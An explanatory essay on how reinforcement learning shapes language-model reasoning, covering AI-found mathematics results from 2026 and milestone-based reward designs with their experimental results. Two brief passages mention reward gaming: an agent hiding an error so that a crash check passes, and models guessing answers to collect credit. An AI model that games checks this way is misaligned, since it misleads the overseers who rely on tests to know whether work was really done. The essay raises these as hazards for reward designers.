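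In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared several explanations for the difference between a model trained by reinforcement learning and its pretrained version. The experiment altered the pretrained version's behavior on hard competition problems to see what would account for that difference. The paper's subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". That would put reinforcement learning between teaching a whole new method and repeating old ones more reliably, though the experiment covers only one trained model.

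Saying that a model "could already" solve something can also be misleading, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability and would write any proof with enough attempts. If training raises its success rate from one in a million to 60%, the model has a new ability for any practical purpose.

Pass@k doesn't measure whether a method is one people would use, so someone has to read the solutions to find out. A pretrained model's rarest solution might be one that no person would think of, and a newly solved problem might need only a textbook technique.

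### An eighty-year-old problem in geometry

Research mathematics is a good place to look for unfamiliar methods because experts can compare a proof with earlier published work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which is unprecedented in the history of science.

Mathematicians have examined one of the earlier results especially closely. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place $n$ points on a plane. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. It found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number above zero. (In a simplified version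 of the proof, $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed positive number refutes the conjecture.)

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The AI replaced these with points from an endless sequence of larger and increasingly complex number systems. Mathematicians had already shown that suitable sequences exist and had used them in other fields, but using ever larger systems for this problem was new.

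Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of the original grid. To find it, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well. Few people would meet all these conditions. Bloom thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by persisting with routes that a person would dismiss as not worth the time.

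The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to estimate how many hints an expert would have needed. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to Gowers when he thought about the problem. A few more hints would lead the expert from the grid to the larger number systems. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the human solution of a related Erdős problem, which brought several surprising ideas into the field.

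In this case, a human assumption had held people back. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they probably spent most of their effort trying to prove it. A designer who asked them for milestones might well have rewarded progress toward a proof, and an agent building better arrangements of points would have received no reward until it finished. The model's pretraining data presumably contained many statements of the same belief, yet the model still found the counterexample. According to Gowers, nobody intervened after the model was given the problem.

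### New methods or new combinations?

Accounts of later results also describe familiar ideas used in unexpected ways. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but that this one did not. The number theorist Alexander Dunn, who had helped develop some of the proof's techniques, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

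Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognized his own trick in the work of OpenAI's model. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says the model used it to solve two problems that he thinks could hardly be further apart. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned.

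Others would like the human contribution to get more credit. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo on examples found by Anthropic's model Claude. Someone had to reverse-engineer them to discover that they exploited work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. Anthropic similarly describes an earlier result of Claude's, on the Riemann zeta function, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

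The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more willing to call the ideas new. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers and expects mathematicians to find more uses for them once they understand them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Dunn and Sauer say, because combining old techniques in a way nobody had tried is a new idea. Much of human mathematics works like that, and Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

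Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were general proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among them. This counts against a possibility Gowers raised, that AI has an advantage only in certain kinds of problem, such as finding a counterexample, which might take many attempts but little insight. Gowers himself had predicted that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain this way.

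A better test may eventually come from the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people will need years to extract and explain the proof's ideas. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

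In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a rough map of the proof by sorting its steps, and those of four other computer-checked proofs, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Both figures were higher than in the other four proofs, three of which people had found. Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

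The map suggests that AI can combine more fields than people usually do, which would fit the accounts of the other results. But Zador, who points out that he isn't a mathematician, assigned the steps to fields automatically, mostly from the names of files and results. A proof of 17 million lines can also draw on more fields than a short one simply because it is longer.

On the evidence so far, AI mathematics uses mostly human ideas, but some of its approaches are ones that people had missed or rejected. An agent can therefore find strategies that no person had found while still using what it learned from people.

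### What the laboratories don't disclose

The laboratories haven't published enough to justify crediting outcome rewards for these discoveries. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's geometry result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, but that description gives little information about how OpenAI rewarded the model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 October results. These materials would show how the model approached a problem, but not which rewards OpenAI used to train it.

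DeepSeek's methods aren't a reliable guide either. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness was hard to determine, and rewarded only final answers it could check. A laboratory could now use Lean to check complete proofs and reward the correct ones. It could also reward useful intermediate results or have another model grade each step.

Human guidance is a further complication. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, and McBurnett quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that his part mattered more earlier. If the models were rewarded only for complete proofs, their discoveries would support the case for outcome rewards. If they were also rewarded for intermediate steps, their discoveries would show that such rewards needn't keep a model from finding what people had missed.

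## Reward designs that leave other routes open

A laboratory that rewards intermediate steps can design the rewards so that an agent loses little or no reward by taking a different route. Most of the published designs date from 2026. They do more to correct the rewards than to make the agent try other routes.

### Full credit for any route that works

In the two-route example, the human route collects 0.6 in milestone rewards and passes the tests 60% of the time, while the shortcut collects none and passes 90% of the time. One fix is to give the full 0.6 to every attempt that passes, whichever milestones it reached, and let failed attempts keep what they collected. The human route still averages 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the shortcut's average rises from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, so training now favors the shortcut.

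*ELLA* (2021) gets a similar effect by subtracting a successful attempt's intermediate rewards at the final step, so a success earns the same total whether or not it collected any. If failed attempts keep their intermediate rewards, the human route averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, less than the shortcut's 0.9.

Progressive point matching, the method that Fu and colleagues developed, applies full credit to long reasoning problems. A language model reads one correct solution and lists the intermediate results in it, ending with the answer. For a word problem about schools, the list might include "the total number of schools is x + 8" and "x = 3". Another language model then reads the agent's attempt and marks which of these points it has reached. If the reference solution has $n$ points, $s_1^{\text{ref}}$ to $s_n^{\text{ref}}$, and the last one is the goal, the attempt's score in state $s$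 is the number of points reached so far:

$$\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(s_i^{\text{ref}} \in s)$$

The method divides the attempt into segments, such as turns or quarters of the text, and rewards each segment by how much it raises the score:

$$\hat{r}(s_t, a_t) = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

On its own, this scoring favors attempts that follow the reference solution. With five points, an attempt that goes straight to the answer would earn one, while an attempt that follows the reference solution and fails at the end would earn four. Fu and colleagues therefore record which points depend on which others. A point counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, even if the attempt never mentions the point itself. Every point is a prerequisite of the goal, so reaching the goal by any route earns all five.

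The best policies under this rule are the same as under outcome rewards. The score starts at zero, so the rewards in an attempt add up to its final score, $\phi(s_T)$. This is $n$ if the attempt reaches the goal and at most $n - 1$ otherwise. A policy can therefore average $n$ only by reaching the goal every time, which is also the only way to earn the maximum outcome reward.

### When no policy always succeeds

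The proof assumes that some policy reaches the goal "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Without that assumption, the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. Suppose there are five points, each worth 1, and the agent has only two possible policies. One always reaches four points but never the goal, so it earns 4. The other reaches all five, including the goal, half the time and none otherwise, so it averages 2.5. Training would favor the first policy.

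The two-route example is a milder case of this. If the three milestones and the goal are worth one point each, the human route averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 points, and the shortcut averages 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Point matching would give the agent no reason to prefer the shortcut, even though it fails only a quarter as often.

The problem arises because failed attempts keep their points. Potential-based shaping subtracts the points when an attempt ends, so it doesn't need the assumption, but GRPO then scores all failed attempts the same. Fu and colleagues keep the points because they want the model to learn from failures.

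Fu and colleagues usually add the outcome reward, which makes the problem less severe. If the points are scaled to total 1, the policy that always reaches four of the five earns 0.8. The policy that succeeds half the time earns 0.5 from points and 0.5 from outcomes, for a total of 1.0, so training now favors it. Training would still favor the first policy if the second succeeded less than 40% of the time.

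Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the result that training should eventually reach. An unfinished attempt earns several points if it follows the reference solution, but few or none if it takes another route. An agent that rarely finishes will therefore get most of its reward from following the reference solution.

### How much faster the agent learns

Fu and colleagues compare rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average training update divided by the standard deviation of the updates. If this ratio halves, training needs four times as many attempts for an equally reliable update. In their model, the agent reaches each of $n$ points with probability $p$ once it has reached that point's prerequisites.

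| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attempts needed grow like |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{-n}$ |
| Point matching, one score per attempt | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n$ |
| Point matching, one score per turn | At least $1/\log n$ | At most $(\log n)^2$ |

For 50 points and an 80% chance of reaching each, the values in the last column are about 70,000, 50 and 15, ignoring constant factors. The results for point matching also hold only under certain conditions on how the points depend on one another. The ratio can be lower if a long chain of points leads to a great many others that all become reachable at once.

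The theorem assumes that the agent works on one particular point each turn, in a fixed order. It therefore describes how quickly the agent learns the reference route, not whether the agent would find another.

Experiments on GSM-Infinite, a generator of artificial math word problems, fit the theory fairly well. Problems are rated harder when their shortest solution takes more operations. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately with several rewards, using the same number of training tokens each time. The table shows the share of problems the model solved.

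| Training | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Reward for logically correct steps | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the easiest problems, the model already succeeded often enough to learn from outcomes, and scoring each segment did slightly worse than the outcome reward. On problems with 16 operations, scoring each segment did about five times as well as the outcome reward. Rewarding correct steps helped little on the harder problems, perhaps because a model can write many true statements that don't bring it closer to the answer.

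When the researchers removed the outcome reward, the success rate on the hardest problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model's. They think this reward helps the model learn to format its answer and finish within the length limit. The success rate also fell, to 7.1%, when they restored GRPO's usual step of dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

### Math problems the model had never solved

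Fu and colleagues next took 382 hard math problems from the collection used for POPE, which trains a model on the openings of worked solutions. Their starting model, with 4 billion parameters, had failed each problem 16 times in a row. It could sometimes finish them when given the first ten paragraphs of a solution written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers limited attempts to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training, then allowed about 16,000 when testing the model on the same problems.

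They also tried two stricter versions of point matching. One gave credit only for points reached in the reference solution's order, which makes it close to imitation. The other accepted any order but dropped the rule that a later point gives credit for the ones it depends on. The table shows the share of problems solved within eight attempts.

| Training | 4,000-token limit | 8,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
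| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Points in the reference order only | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Points in any order, without credit for skipped points | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Full point matching | 14.8% | 12.5% |

POPE, trained only with the shorter limit, reached 6.3%. Outcome rewards achieved nothing because the model almost never succeeded. Before training, the model had never solved any of the problems within the shorter limit, so it could learn only from the intermediate points. Some of what it learned still carried over to complete solutions.

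The strict order eliminated most or all of the gain, in one of the few direct comparisons between a reward that fixes the route and one that leaves it partly open. This doesn't show that the strict order kept the model from a better strategy. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to reach some of the points. If it can't reach the third, a strict order gives it no reward for the fourth or fifth, so it has less to learn from.

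Credit for skipped points made a clear difference with the 4,000-token limit but hardly any with the 8,000-token limit. The experiments also depart from the theory in how they work out which points depend on which. The language model that does this is told not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant. A correct answer by another route might therefore miss some points, in which case the proof wouldn't apply.

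With the longer limit, the trained model tended to guess an answer and stop early, which Fu and colleagues attribute to pressure to finish within the limit. Like an outcome reward, a reward that gives full credit for a right answer reached by any route also gives full credit for a lucky guess.

On a broader set of math problems, which the untrained model could often solve, point matching had no consistent advantage. On the AIME 2025 contest, the model trained with GRPO on outcomes solved 56.0% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 53.5% for point matching. The gap is less than one of the contest's 30 problems. On HMMT 2025, another contest, point matching led 37.9% to 35.4%. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions reduced its AIME score from 51.0% to 9.8%.

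Point matching also needs a correct solution to every training problem. Such solutions are available for contest mathematics, but not for problems that nobody has solved.

### Fading the milestones out

A designer can also reduce the milestone rewards as the agent improves. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents one such method, MVPO, which builds on GiGPO's comparisons between actions taken in the same situation. Early in training on the simulated store WebShop, about 65% of steps had no useful comparison under GiGPO, compared with over 90% under ordinary GRPO.

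When every attempt from a situation earned the same reward, MVPO uses an estimate of how promising each situation is. The estimate rises with the milestones reached and with the success rate of attempts that passed through similar situations, and falls if the agent is looping. People wrote the list of milestones, which for WebShop includes reaching the search results and opening a product page. MVPO adjusts each milestone's weight during training according to how well that milestone predicts further progress.

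MVPO multiplies this milestone term by

$$\kappa = \max\left(\kappa_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{\bar{s} - s_0}{1 - s_0}\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the success rate at the start, $\bar{s}$ is a running average of the current success rate, and $\kappa$ can't exceed 1. On the household game ALFWorld, success rose from about 13% to 82.5% during training. The fraction is then 0.695/0.87, or 0.80, so the milestone term fell to 0.20 of its original strength. On WebShop, where success rose from 3% to 61.2%, it fell only to 0.40.

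Fading made a large difference on WebShop. A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 65.0% of the time with GiGPO alone, 60.4% with milestones at constant strength and 70.3% with fading milestones. WebShop also gives partial credit, and on that score the agent with constant milestones nearly matched the one with fading milestones, 83.4 to 84.6, so it seems to have got close to the right purchase without completing it correctly. These figures are averages over three training runs that varied by several points, so constant milestones may not have been worse than none.

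On ALFWorld, the milestones helped mostly early in training. After 60 updates, MVPO succeeded 57.0% of the time and GiGPO 37.5%. By update 90, the gap had shrunk to 1.5 points, though MVPO finished about four points ahead.

If milestone rewards fade to zero, only the outcome reward remains and the shortcut is once again the best strategy. Partial fading can also make the shortcut best. Suppose a designer applied MVPO's formula to the 0.6 in milestone rewards from the two-route example, after the agent's success rate on the human route had risen from 2% to 60%. The formula would multiply the milestone rewards by 0.41, leaving 0.24. The human route would then earn 0.84, less than the 0.90 a well-practiced shortcut would earn.

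But an agent that has hardly practiced the shortcut would still earn more on the human route, even after the milestone rewards had faded away. Fading corrects the rewards for an agent fully skilled at both strategies, but it doesn't make up for the missing practice. To prevent that gap, fading would have to begin while the agent still took the shortcut fairly often, which is also when the agent most needs the milestones.

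Fading out an extra reward too soon can hurt an agent's performance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) compares steadily reducing a curiosity bonus to zero with keeping the bonus and gradually adding a correction to preserve the best policy. The paper reports that the second method kept task rewards higher later in training, and attributes this to the bonus still guiding the agent. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) similarly notes that removing an extra reward for part of training involves a trade-off between its benefits and drawbacks.

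### Letting a copy do the exploring

Milestones can also guide exploration without being part of the main agent's reward. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) copies the agent and briefly trains the copy on rewards for intermediate steps. The copy then makes a batch of attempts, which RSPO rewards only for their outcomes. The main agent learns from its own attempts and the copy's most successful ones, which make up one-eighth of the data. The cycle then repeats with a new copy.

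If the copy collects milestones without finishing, its attempts score zero and give the main agent no incentive to imitate them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised GRPO's success rate by 5.7 percentage points on ALFWorld and 5.5 on WebShop. The step rewards came from a network trained to predict the outcome, so the experiment didn't test milestones chosen by people.

The main agent still sees whichever successes the copy finds. If the intermediate rewards lead the copy along the human route, most of its successful attempts will use that route, and the main agent will get more practice with it. Each new copy also starts from the main agent, so progress that hasn't yet led to a success is lost. That makes the method less suitable for an agent that needs long milestone training before its first success.

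### Milestones from the agent's own successes

*MileGPO* takes milestones from the agent's own attempts instead of having a person write them. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the method combines these attempts into a map of the situations the agent visited. A situation that appears in a successful attempt can become a milestone. Its score depends mainly on how much higher the success rate is among attempts that visited it than among all eight, and on what share of the successful attempts passed through it.

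The share of successes favors common routes. Suppose seven of eight attempts to place an order go through the product page and five of them succeed, while the eighth uses the quick-order page and also succeeds. The group's success rate is 75%. Attempts that visited the product page succeeded 71% of the time, so the page gets nothing for raising the success rate, but it appeared in five of the six successes and scores 0.83. The quick-order page scores 0.25 for its higher success rate and 0.17 for its share of the successes, or 0.42 in total. It gets half the score of the product page even though it worked every time. (A smaller term, for how well connected each page is to others, would probably widen the gap.)

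A later stage of MileGPO compares the actions the agent took from the same situation. Here it would raise the quick-order page's score, because choosing it led to success more often than the alternative did. This correction works only if the agent has tried both. If the agent uses the quick-order page in 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no example of it.

Failures can also count against a new route. If a situation appears in at least two failed attempts and no successful one, MileGPO may treat it as a trap and penalize moves toward it, though with a quarter of the weight it gives milestones. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use the quick-order page could easily fail there twice, and the penalty would then discourage it from practicing there.

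The experiments support checking inferred milestones carefully. GraphGPO, which MileGPO extends, scores each action by how close it brings the agent to a successful ending.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| With inferred milestones, all weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| With weights based on the milestones' scores | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

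Simply taking milestones from successful attempts did slightly worse than using no milestones. The full method did better, but each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

MileGPO also can't find milestones when every attempt fails. It can then only discourage the agent from returning to the same situations. A person who knows how to do the task can supply milestones before the first success, when the agent has the least to learn from.

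Designers can also avoid choosing a route by rewarding each step for how much it raises the chance of success. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned nothing from this kind of reward on the star networks because all its answers were wrong. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on math problems. Their model finished each solution four times from each of five places.

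The method's extra solutions used 91% of all the tokens the model generated, so the same number of tokens allowed 50 updates with step rewards or 584 with outcome rewards alone. After the same number of updates, step rewards were 1.5 percentage points ahead of outcome rewards alone, but they were 14.3 points behind with the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. Singh and colleagues got a better result by choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points for the same number of tokens.

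Most of the milestone experiments compare agents after equal numbers of updates, which can miss the extra time each update takes. That time depends on how the designer checks for milestones. MVPO's extra calculations added only about 0.2% to the time for each update, because simple programs could recognize the milestones from the text of the game or web page.

### What a designer can choose

A milestone restricts the agent less if it checks the state of the task rather than the action that produced it. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues use the game's own feedback to detect that an object has become hot, so the agent can heat it in any way the game allows. By contrast, Zhou and Li's milestones for question answering include issuing a search, which an agent that already knows the answer doesn't need to do. The bug-fixing agent could earn a reward when the program stops crashing on the reported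 input, instead of when the agent opens the faulty file, so that both a direct repair and a wrapper would qualify.

Checking states is only a partial solution. A check for visiting the product page would miss an order placed through the quick-order page. An agent could also stop a crash by hiding the error, so final tests are still needed to check whether the bug is fixed. Grading the result, as Zhou and colleagues did for contest entries, avoids the first problem because the grade doesn't depend on which pages the agent visited.

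A few coarse milestones can often provide nearly all the benefit. In the earlier 50-step example, five milestones reduced the expected wait for a first success to 47 attempts, whereas rewarding all 50 steps separately would give about 62. Using fewer milestones also leaves fewer that a better route might miss.

Milestone rewards should also be small compared with the reward for success. The training method has to keep them small, so it shouldn't divide rewards by each group's standard deviation as GRPO does.

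If an agent might be able to succeed without reaching every milestone, the designer should give every successful attempt full milestone credit. Failed attempts still earn different amounts, so the reward remains informative when no attempt succeeds. The designer has to recognize success but doesn't have to anticipate the better route. The designer should also include a separate reward for success, so that an agent that usually gets close doesn't earn more than one that often finishes.

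The agent also has to try other routes before any of these rewards can favor them. DeepMind let AlphaStar choose its own strategy in some training games. A designer could similarly leave milestones out of some groups of attempts. Once the agent succeeds occasionally, the designer could see from those groups which successful routes it finds without milestones.

It's hard to predict which tasks need milestones. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested extra rewards in small grid worlds, including some that a language model wrote and then revised after short trials. In one world, where the agent had to find its way through a corridor of locked rooms, it succeeded 86.7% of the time with the revised rewards and 29.2% with human-designed ones. In another, where it had to get through a gap in a strip of lava, it succeeded 64.4% of the time with no extra rewards, 63.1% with the human-designed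 ones and 54.4% with the revised ones. A designer would have to train a version on outcomes alone to discover that the extra rewards were unnecessary.
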